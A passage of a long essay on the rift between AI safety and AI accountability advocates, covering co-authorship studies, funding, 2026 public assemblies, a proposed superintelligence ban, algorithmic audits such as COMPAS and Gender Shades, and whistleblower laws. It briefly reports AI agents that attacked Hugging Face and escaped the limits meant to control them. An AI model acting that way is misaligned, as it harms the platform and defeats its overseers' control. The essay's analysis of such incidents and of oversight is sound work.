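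The third reading is easier to test than the idea of a marketing campaign because it doesn't depend on guesses about motives. It also requires more proof, because anyone who says the warnings are wrong has to show where Häggström's steps fail. Narayanan and Kapoor respond mostly to the second and third steps. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, leaving time to adapt, and they think people can keep control of very capable systems by limiting what those systems may do. The Hugging Face attack is a difficult case for them because the limits failed, though OpenAI had enforced them badly.

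### The dispute over capabilities

Defenders of the existential-risk view also reply that many of their critics were wrong about what AI could do. In 2023 Gebru and her co-authors accused the letter's signatories of exaggerating the capabilities of automated systems. Their term for a language model, "stochastic parrot", implies that it strings together likely words without understanding them. Other sceptics listed GPT-4's mistakes in reasoning, and Häggström replied that people make such mistakes too.

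Results since then have weakened the case for this scepticism. In July 2025 general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The programmer Simon Willison writes in his comments on the July letters that Anthropic now produces 80 percent of its code with its own AI tool, and that OpenAI used a model to cut the cost of running its services by 20 percent. Both companies have a commercial interest in these last two figures, but the evidence from the agents' attack on Hugging Face doesn't depend on marketing claims. *Prospect* still maintained in 2026 that AI's real successes come from models that do one thing very well, such as DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. This view was reasonable in 2021 but is hard to defend now.

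The critics' other claims have held up better. Exam results can't settle the philosophical question of whether a language model understands anything. Companies do exaggerate. Loi and colleagues cite Altman's suggestion that AGI could arrive in 2025, and by most definitions it did not. Growing capability supports only Häggström's first two steps, since it shows that very capable machines may come soon but not which goals they will have.

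Most of the movement's case never depended on AI being weak. Michigan's fraud detector was crude software, and it still accused tens of thousands of people. AlgorithmWatch has adjusted to the new results, and Loi and colleagues write that "highly capable models already demand urgent governance". By underestimating AI's capabilities, the movement has probably lost some credibility with engineers, who use these systems every day and know what they can do.

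## How far the accountability and safety communities are apart

Two recent studies measure how far apart the accountability movement and the AI safety community are, at least among researchers. Most accounts of the quarrel rely instead on what the angriest people on each side have said about the other. Both studies compare "AI ethics" (research on fairness, bias and the social effects of AI) with "AI safety" (research on keeping capable systems reliable and under control).

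### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

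They sorted these papers by counting keywords. Papers with only safety keywords were classed as pure safety (2,874 papers), those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics (2,959), and those with both as mixed (609). They scored authors in the same way, based on their papers.

Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1 percent of the links between co-authors stay within one field, compared with about half if people had chosen their co-authors at random. They describe these links as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but that cannot be right. Someone who has written only pure safety papers can't have written one with someone who has written only pure ethics papers, because the paper would have to be both. The 17 percent of links that connect the two fields must therefore involve authors with a mixed record whom the study counted on one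 side.

Of the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of the papers, 51 percent have used the vocabulary of both fields.

The method itself also creates some of the separation. If two people's only papers are two safety papers they wrote together, those papers both link them and give them the same label. Roytburg and Miller check their result by shuffling the labels at random among authors. This removes the effect from the baseline but not from the 83.1 percent.

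Their figures on distance are more informative. The table shows what share of author pairs a chain of co-authors connects.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 links | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 links | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 links | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

A safety author and an ethics author are more likely to be connected within five links than two ethics authors are. The two fields are still somewhat separate, because fewer cross-field pairs are connected than the 21.5 percent expected if the field labels were random. But ethics research is itself scattered, so a gap between the fields explains only part of the distance.

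Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure is still 52.9 percent when the field labels are shuffled, so the same few people would look indispensable under almost any division of these authors into two groups.

### Who discusses whom

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (released in March 2026 and since revised), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's field. They sorted papers by where they appeared, not by keywords. Their ethics sample is all 1,775 papers published at FAccT and a similar conference, AIES, from 2018 to July 2025. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so their sample of 1,780 safety papers combines an earlier collection with work by 35 laboratories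 and individual researchers.

A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field's positions, and again on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. The 95.4 percent of papers that scored 1 or 2 on both scales count as "disengaged". Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 combine the fields' concerns without discussing their disagreements, 59 combine the concerns and discuss the disagreements, and 32 attack the other field's position.

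Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tension, but their measure can't detect a refusal. It counts a study of bias in skin-cancer software as disengaged, even though such a study has no reason to discuss AI systems that deceive their developers. Judging whether 95.4 percent is high would require the same figure for two neighbouring fields that aren't considered to be in conflict, such as computer vision and robotics.

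The scores are also uncertain. The two researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately (0.48 on engagement and 0.38 on combination, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

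Comparing the two fields with each other avoids some of these problems. About 1.5 percent of ethics papers (26) confront the other field, compared with 0.3 percent of safety papers (6). Safety papers are somewhat more likely to build a common approach (2.1 percent, compared with 1.2 percent of ethics papers). These figures fit Häggström's complaint that the hostility comes mostly from one side, but the counts are small and cover only published papers, not social media posts.

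When researchers in the two fields engage with each other's work, they tend to argue about values. Roughly a third of the papers that engage closely with the other side are about moral reasoning or teaching a model what people want, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. None of the closely engaged papers is about making models robust against attack, the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers. This is a missed opportunity, because Cooper and colleagues had hoped that research on robustness would help to hold developers to account.

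Among the papers that build a common approach, 13 of the 38 from safety call for outside oversight with real authority, for example through audits or incident reports, but only 1 of the 21 from ethics does. This is probably because an ethics researcher can write about audits without mentioning AI safety, and the paper then counts as disengaged.

Research on AI ethics does not represent the accountability movement well. Conference proceedings leave out the movement's union contracts, ACLU lawsuits and newspaper investigations, and many people who publish on fairness work for the companies the movement wants to restrain. Kasirzadeh herself has a position at Google DeepMind. In Roytburg and Miller's sample, more than half of the pure ethics papers come from general conferences on machine learning and language technology rather than from FAccT and AIES. Someone who removes gender bias from a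 translation program may have no objection to Google. The safety samples have the same weakness, because they leave out campaigners such as the Future of Life Institute.

### Who pays

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that money may cause more of the conflict than ideas do, but they did not study it.

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Georgetown University $55 million in 2019 to start a centre on security and technology. In 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single round. The Future of Life Institute has separate funding from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. The gift was worth about $665 million on paper.

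The accountability side long had nothing comparable. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, announced a coalition called Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years. That is $100 million a year, more than twice the $40 million safety round of 2025. But the pledge also covers education, the arts and other subjects that have little to do with holding companies accountable, while the safety round was only part of what one funder spends on safety. These sums therefore don't show which side is richer, but the accountability movement is no longer obviously the poorer one.

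Critics of the safety funders object mainly to the funders' ties to the AI industry. In a 2022 article for *Wired*, Gebru argued that a few technology billionaires were paying for a movement that claimed to make AI safe while helping to build the companies racing to develop it. There is some evidence for her claim. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the 2017 grant, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was also funding a programme that placed fellows in congressional offices working on AI.

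A safety advocate can answer that accountability work is also funded by technology money. Pierre Omidyar founded eBay, and Mozilla has earned most of its income for years from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in its browser. FAccT has taken sponsorship from large technology companies, although it suspended Google's in 2021 after Gebru's departure. None of this proves that a funder changed anyone's conclusions. The stronger complaint is about conflicts of interest, especially where a funder has owned shares in a company whose conduct its grantees assess.

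### Two assemblies

Each community held a large public meeting in the autumn of 2026. The Future of Life Institute organised the Pro-Human Assembly in a Washington hotel on 15 September. According to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), nearly 300 people attended, including religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. The best-known speakers were Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist.

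Much of what Sanders said could have come from AI Now. He complained that a handful of very rich people had made nearly all the decisions about AI. The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* reports that he promoted a fund that would share out the AI companies' wealth and give the public a role in managing the companies. Alex Bores, whom the industry's super PAC had spent millions to defeat, also spoke. Representative Lori Trahan argued for her bill with Obernolte, describing it as one small step among many.

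The speakers agreed about the oligarchs but not about China. Sanders wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a slowdown. Bannon wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories, and The New Republic reports an awkward silence. A coalition that includes both men would struggle to write a treaty, though it can probably agree to block something.

AI Now and More Perfect Union, a pro-labour media organisation, held the People's AI Assembly at Webster Hall in Manhattan on 19 October. AI Now's *Press* page lists coverage of an overflowing hall where the audience cheered Lina Khan, former head of the FTC, and the writers Arundhati Roy, Karen Hao and Naomi Klein. The actress Ilana Glazer interviewed New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, on stage. None of the speakers named in these reports appeared at both assemblies.

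The New York speakers talked mainly about AI that people already have to live with. Mamdani had banned it from elementary and middle schools, and AI-generated pictures from property listings. He accused companies of trying to escape accountability by treating their own developers as the only people fit to regulate AI, according to TechRadar's *Nothing has to be*. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium* that he also promised to press the state's governor to sign a wider moratorium on data centres. Klein told Democracy Now! in *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026) that resistance to AI is "really a resistance to oligarch power".

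The two meetings had a common opponent but different central demands. The Washington audience applauded loudest for a ban on AI systems that do not exist yet, while the speakers in New York wanted the power to refuse systems already in existence.

### The ban on superintelligence

The call for a ban came from the safety side. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at almost everything, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Bannon, Prince Harry and the former national security adviser Susan Rice. The organisers' publicity featured scientists, politicians and celebrities, but not the founders of AI Now, DAIR or the Algorithmic Justice League. Their absence is only weak evidence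 that they opposed the ban, since they may not have been asked to sign.

The institute's later Pro-Human AI Declaration provides better evidence. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which summarises reporting by The Verge, says the declaration grew out of a meeting of about 90 people in New Orleans in January 2026. The organisers kept the guest list secret from the guests and invited nobody from the industry. When the declaration was published in March, its signatories included the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers, the technology arm of the AFL-CIO and Meredith Whittaker. Whittaker had once called the existential danger a ghost story, and she may still think so. But the declaration also opposes the concentration of power and demands accountability from companies, so she had reasons to sign unrelated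 to extinction.

At the Washington assembly, Sanders announced that he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill the following week to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill goes further than the 2025 statement, which specified when its ban could end. Casar described the aim as a ban on systems "too powerful for humans to control". thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, credits his conversion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk.

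A ban of this kind needs a test that regulators can apply before a system exists. They could use the amount of computing power, as Utah's bill did, but that measures a model's size, not whether anyone can control it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped control without being superintelligent.

In The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026), veteran social-justice activists avoid part of the problem by calling for a moratorium on new computing capacity for training the largest models until there are enforceable standards for safety, the environment and transparency. Data centres need land, permits and electricity, so officials can find them. The activists support the moratorium because of surveillance and employers' power over workers, as well as the danger of uncontrollable machines. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*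 also calls for a moratorium, along with a ban on superintelligence.

Others on the left reject talk of extinction. When New York's city council called a hearing on AI in October 2026, the city's Democratic Socialists published a guide for people who wished to testify, *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (DSA Tech Action Working Group, 2026). It complained that the council had acted because of claims about extinction in the distant future and had then invited AI chief executives to explain how to regulate their companies. It suggested that people talk about face recognition and electricity bills. In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026), Merchant, AI Now's journalist in residence, repeats the charge that talk of extinction profits Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company would profit from a permanent ban, however.

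### What both sides ask for

Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner drew up a list of common demands two years before the assemblies. In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (2024), they argued that "doomers" and "ethicists" were making way for lobbyists by fighting each other. Both worked at the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy had paid to start, and Toner had been on OpenAI's board, so they were closer to the safety side.

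They wanted independent auditors, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure of training data and test results, and clear liability for developers of unreasonably dangerous AI. They also wanted governments to hire more experts and pay for better ways to measure what AI can do. Their list omits whistleblower protection, which belongs on it. Gebru publicly asked for something like it shortly before she left Google in 2020, and in June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a right to warn the public about serious risks.

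The two sides want these measures for different reasons.

| Demand | Usual reason on the safety side | Usual reason on the accountability side |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Find dangerous abilities before release | Find errors and discrimination in use |
| Incident reporting | Notice a loss of control early | Find out who was harmed |
| Liability | Make recklessness expensive | Compensate victims |
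| Whistleblower protection | Let staff warn of a catastrophe | Let staff expose misconduct |

People with different reasons can still form an alliance, but their reasons matter when they draft a law. For example, the federal audits in the Great American AI Act would not have covered the supermarket's hiring software. Liability raises a similar problem, because a rejected applicant needs help proving her case, while someone worried about extinction doubts that a lawsuit would be possible afterward.

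The two agendas differ beyond this list. Many safety advocates put international limits on training first, and some would restrict models that anyone can download. The accountability movement wants bans on particular uses such as face recognition, stronger rights for workers, and measures to break up or take over the largest companies, none of which would do much to keep a superhuman machine under control. Sometimes the aims conflict directly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups. A developer who used such methods to pass a safety audit might then fail an audit for discrimination.

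## Audits, investigations and whistleblowing

Safety advocates and accountability advocates both want outsiders to audit AI systems, even if they would look for different problems. An audit tests a system or a company against a stated standard. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) counts a test as an audit only if the testers are separate from the people who built the system and the test serves to hold somebody accountable. This definition excludes an engineering team's routine check of its own model.

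### How an outside audit works

Suppose a civil-rights organization wants to know whether the supermarket chain's hiring software marks people down for time spent caring for relatives. It knows what harm to look for from the rejected applicant's complaint, but it also needs a standard, because "unfair" is too vague to test. It could use the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. US employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 between men and women, or between racial groups, as a warning sign.

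The group sends in 500 pairs of invented applications. The applications in each pair are identical, except that one has a two-year career gap. If 200 applicants without a gap get an interview and only 120 with a gap do, the ratio is 120 ÷ 200 = 0.6. American law doesn't protect people with career gaps as such, so the group would also want to show that most people with such gaps are women.

Access is usually the hardest part. The chain's terms of use may forbid invented applications, and the group can't tell from outside whether the software or a recruiter rejected them. Journalists have obtained data in other ways, such as open-records requests, automated copying of websites, and volunteers who share their own data. American researchers who test a product without permission have also had to worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law.

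A careful auditor sends the results to the company before publishing them and gives it time to reply, a practice that comes from computer security. The company may find a mistake in the audit, fix the product, dispute the method or do nothing. Sometimes it retaliates. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with data from volunteers. Facebook said the researchers had broken its privacy rules.

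A company's own auditors have far better access than outsiders, since they can see training data and test a model before anyone outside the company has heard of it. But their employer can overrule them or keep the results secret, and disagreements can end badly, as when Gebru's dispute with Google ended with her leaving the company.

A firm hired to audit a company sees only what its contract allows. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and decided what it would cover. HireVue later stopped analysing candidates' faces, but only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center had filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. Critics also accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings. Birhane and colleagues put hired firms in the same category as in-house teams because both have a contract with the company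 they examine.

An adversarial audit is done without the company's agreement. The auditor can choose what to examine and publish the findings, but often has no more access than a paying customer. Some regulators can avoid this trade-off between independence and access, because they can demand documents and are not paid by the company.

### *Machine Bias* and two measures of fairness

The best-known adversarial audit is ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016. It examined COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 meant to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, calculated the score from 137 questions about matters such as criminal record, friends' drug use and whether a parent had been to prison. None was about race. Northpointe disclosed some of the factors but kept the calculation secret.

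COMPAS scores could directly affect sentences. In Wisconsin, Paul Zilly had agreed to a plea deal for stealing a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. The judge saw Zilly's scores, threw out the deal and gave him two years in prison. After Northpointe's founder testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, the judge cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without the score.

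ProPublica's reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people from Broward County and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* says their main comparison covered 7,214 people whom they could supposedly follow for two years. They counted any score above 4 as "higher risk" and defined reoffending as a new offence that led to a jail booking, excluding traffic tickets and a few other minor matters.

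| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the second and third rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have a low-risk score.

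Northpointe, now called Equivant, defended the score with the last row. In both groups, roughly six in ten people rated higher-risk reoffended, so the rating meant about the same thing for each. The company's *Response to ProPublica* objects that the reporters' statistics do not account for the groups' different rates of reoffending.

Both sides described the data correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that their measures are tied together by a formula:

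FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people labelled high-risk among those who do not reoffend.
- p, the base rate, is the share of the whole group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share who reoffend among people labelled high-risk.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of people labelled low-risk among those who do reoffend.

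Suppose a score has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.35 in each of two groups of 3,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 1,500 people reoffend, and the score labels 65 percent of them, or 975, as high-risk. Only 60 percent of the high-risk labels are correct, so there must be 975 ÷ 0.6 = 1,625 of them in total. The other 650 labels are wrong, and they fall on 43 percent of the 1,500 people who do not reoffend.

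In the second group the base rate is 0.4. 1,300 people are labeled high-risk, including 780 of the 1,200 who reoffend. The other 520 labels are wrong, but 1,800 people in this group do not reoffend, so the false-positive rate is 29 percent. A high-risk label means the same thing in both groups, yet people who do not reoffend are about one and a half times as likely to get one in the first group as in the second.

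Wrongly labelling 780 people high-risk instead of 520 would raise the second group's false-positive rate to 43 percent. If the score still caught 780 reoffenders, a high-risk label would be right only half the time in that group, compared with 60 percent in the first. Northpointe could fairly call that biased. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the score never labels someone high-risk who would not reoffend, which no real score achieves.

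The formula doesn't determine which measure should count. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which is Northpointe's question, but a defendant who would stay out of trouble wants to know how likely he is to be jailed anyway. Chouldechova also calculates the effect of the difference in false positive rates if a high score brings a harsher penalty. If it added 30 days in jail, the Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend would have spent on average about 6.4 more days in jail (30 × (0.449 − 0.235)) than the white defendants who did not.

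The base rates count only people whom the police caught, so if officers watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, some of the gap between 51 and 39 percent reflects policing. Northpointe's reply explains why the error rates differ, but it doesn't justify jailing people on the basis of the score.

The reporters made one serious mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) points out that they applied the two-year rule inconsistently, which left too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. It hardly changes the false-positive rates, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. The mistake matters more for Northpointe's preferred measure, since the extra reoffenders make high-risk labels look more accurate than they were.

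### Does naming companies change their products?

Northpointe responded to *Machine Bias* by defending its score, and the article started an argument among statisticians that continues today. The first good evidence that an outside audit could change products came from face analysis.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, that classified faces as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified the members' skin on a six-point scale.

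In the spring of 2017 the programs misclassified between 6 and 12 percent of all faces. The error rate was between 20.8 and 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. To check whether poor photographs were to blame, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African pictures, which were of consistent quality and showed people with a wide range of skin colours, and found the same pattern.

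They sent the companies their results in December 2017, and the *New York Times* named all three in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives error rates for darker-skinned women and the number of days each company took to release a new version after receiving the results.

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 | Days to new version |
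|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 189 |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 190 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 66 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | – |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | – |

This looks like strong evidence that naming companies leads them to improve. The three companies that the audit had named improved a great deal, while the two it had not named were about as bad as the named ones had been a year earlier. IBM and Microsoft also mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced the new versions of their systems.

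The improvement has other possible explanations. Face analysis was improving quickly anyway, and 15 months passed between the two tests. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. Kairos is also a poor comparison because the first audit affected it too, and its founder had responded publicly. IBM released its new version so soon that it may have started work before it saw the results. Darker-skinned women gained most, but their error rates also had the most room to fall, since a rate of 0.8 percent can't drop by 30 points.

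The companies might have tuned their software to this particular test. Raji and Buolamwini had not released their collection of photographs, but the first paper described how to rebuild it from public websites. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, while the outside auditors found 17 percent. IBM's figure was lower mainly because it counted only the faces that its software classified with at least 99 percent confidence.

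Publicity probably sped up the improvements, given what IBM and Microsoft said at the time, but the study can't show by how much. A better experiment would test twenty companies, publish the names of ten chosen at random, and test all twenty again a year later.

The improvement was also narrow. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. IBM tried to make its data more diverse with photographs from the website Flickr, whose users had not agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset. People who want to reject face recognition rather than fix it can cite this as a case where an audit led a company to collect more faces.

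In June 2020, during the protests against racism in American policing, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to the police, at least for a time. The protests were surely the immediate cause, but civil-rights groups had been citing the *Gender Shades* audit in their campaigns for two years, and it had given them numbers to use.

### What studies of auditing find

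Birhane and colleagues conclude that audits seldom lead to product changes, recalls or new rules, which makes *Gender Shades* unusual. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples of audits by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultancies and governments. Among the academic studies of particular products, models or algorithms, about a third mention bias in their abstracts, but only 14 percent mention accountability. Many researchers publish their measurements of a problem and take no further action.

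They judge that journalists' audits have had the greatest effect and that campaigners have often succeeded too, usually through the courts. Foxglove, a British non-profit law firm, helped overturn an algorithm that set students' A-level grades and another that the Home Office used to sort visa applications. Academic audits occasionally have an effect as well. After one examined 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures for training AI, the collection's creators withdrew it.

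The comparison between professions isn't fair, though. For journalism, Birhane and colleagues looked at ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent outlets that investigate algorithms. For academia, they searched whole conference proceedings. Famous investigations will nearly always look more effective than ordinary papers, and the study doesn't count journalistic investigations that changed nothing. To compare success rates, researchers would have to list every audit of each kind before learning its outcome.

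Their advice is more convincing. An auditor should name the company, say exactly what it should change, and plan how to reach the people who can make it do so. They found that the timing of an audit, before or after release, mattered less than these choices. Naming the company publicly, combined with press coverage, tended to bring the most visible changes. But a very specific demand can let a company fix one fault and leave the rest of the system alone, as *Gender Shades* showed.

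*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) builds on this work and asks auditors to state why they are assessing a system before they decide how. It also repeats a warning about "audit-washing", in which a powerful company uses an audit to look accountable when it is not. But it is too optimistic in claiming that the real-world audits in the earlier study often lead to significant sanctions, since Birhane and colleagues themselves call such impact "fairly uncommon". Its example is a British fine of £12.7 million against TikTok in 2023. That fine came from a privacy regulator with legal powers that most auditors lack, and it punished the misuse of children's data rather than a faulty algorithm.

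Other researchers want to make audits easier. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and more than thirty co-authors proposed standard forms for reporting flaws in AI models and legal protection for people who test them in good faith. They also proposed a shared system for passing on reports, because the same flaw often appears in several companies' models. Security researchers have had similar arrangements for years, and many companies now pay them for the bugs they find.

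### Auditing generative AI

COMPAS gave each defendant one score, but a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so an auditor needs many answers to each kind of question. The chatbot's maker can also replace the underlying model overnight, so the results may be out of date by the time they are published.

The BBC's audit of chatbots is one of the few that have been repeated. In the first round, published in February 2025, BBC journalists rated answers by ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news, and found significant problems in 51 percent of the answers. For the second round, published that October, the European Broadcasting Union brought together 22 public-service media organisations from 18 countries. They rated about 3,000 answers in 14 languages and found significant problems in 45 percent. About a third of the answers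 had serious faults in their sourcing, and a fifth had major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers.

The fall from 51 to 45 percent means little, since the second study added new countries and languages. The BBC's own results, which fell from 51 to 37 percent, are easier to compare. But as with the improvement after *Gender Shades*, it is hard to tell whether the first study caused the fall, because the companies were updating their models throughout and there was no comparison company that the study had not named. The broadcasters compete with chatbots for their audience, so they had an interest in finding mistakes, though others can easily check whether an article was misquoted.

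In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X discovered that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs if asked. The Paris-based non-profit AI Forensics audited Grok by collecting some 20,000 images that the chatbot had generated between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53 percent contained people in minimal clothing, most of whom appeared to be women, and that about 2 percent showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger.

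On 9 January X restricted Grok's image tool on the network to paying users, and within another week it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. X acted far more quickly than IBM or Microsoft had. But Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok in the meantime, and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation, so the audit was at most one of several causes. Reuters reporters tested Grok again afterwards and still got sexualised images.

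The broadcasters chose their own questions, so they can't say how often ordinary users get a bad answer. AI Forensics counted what users had asked for, which it could do only because Grok posted its pictures in public. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same kind of count for ChatGPT, because they can't draw a random sample of its private conversations.

### What only insiders can see

Outside testers can see what a product does, but they can seldom learn what its maker knew about any problems or how a model behaved before release. The public mostly depends on employees to disclose this information, and companies have several ways to discourage them.

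In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. They weren't allowed to reveal that the agreement existed, and if they refused to sign, they could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused, though he said his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

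In response to the report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed about the clause, which he claimed not to have known about. Within about a week, the company told former employees that it would not enforce the clause and released most of them from the promise. No outside audit could have discovered these terms, which became public only because people were willing to break their silence about them and a reporter could check the documents.

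Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. American companies, for example, may not stop employees from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, even by contract. But the OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who asked for a right to warn in June 2024 pointed out that many of the risks they worried about weren't illegal.

California has since filled part of this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The biggest developers must also set up an anonymous internal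 channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

The act protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not qualify. Its threshold for a catastrophic risk is also high, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, about the same as in the Great American AI Act. California's law would not protect an employee of the hiring-software vendor who knew about the penalty for career gaps.

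EU law protects more people and covers more kinds of harm. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, which also regulates hiring software. The directive protects workers in any role, along with contractors and job applicants. It also protects people who go to the press, but usually only if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent or obvious.

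Leaked documents can add to test results by showing what a company permitted. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots had held sexual conversations with test accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured but tightened some of its settings. In August Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, on what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The document, which Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved, allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child.

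Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages a mistake and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Two weeks later it announced that it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. After the first report Meta could still dismiss the behaviour as provoked by testers, but it could hardly say that about its own written rules. The document was also stronger evidence than an insider's opinion, such as Coxon's warning when he left Anthropic, because Meta could confirm or deny that it was real.

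Reuters did not say who supplied the document. If the source was an employee in California, the state's new act would probably not have protected them even if it had already been in force. A newspaper is not on the act's list of permitted recipients, and the harm, however serious, was not a catastrophe as the act defines it.

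## Laws that require testing, disclosure and assessment

Researchers choose which products to audit, and leaks depend on employees who take risks. Some legislatures have tried to rely less on luck by making companies produce the evidence themselves. Most of their laws have the same four parts:

- a trigger, which determines which systems or companies the law covers
- a duty, such as testing a product, publishing a report or assessing whom the product may harm
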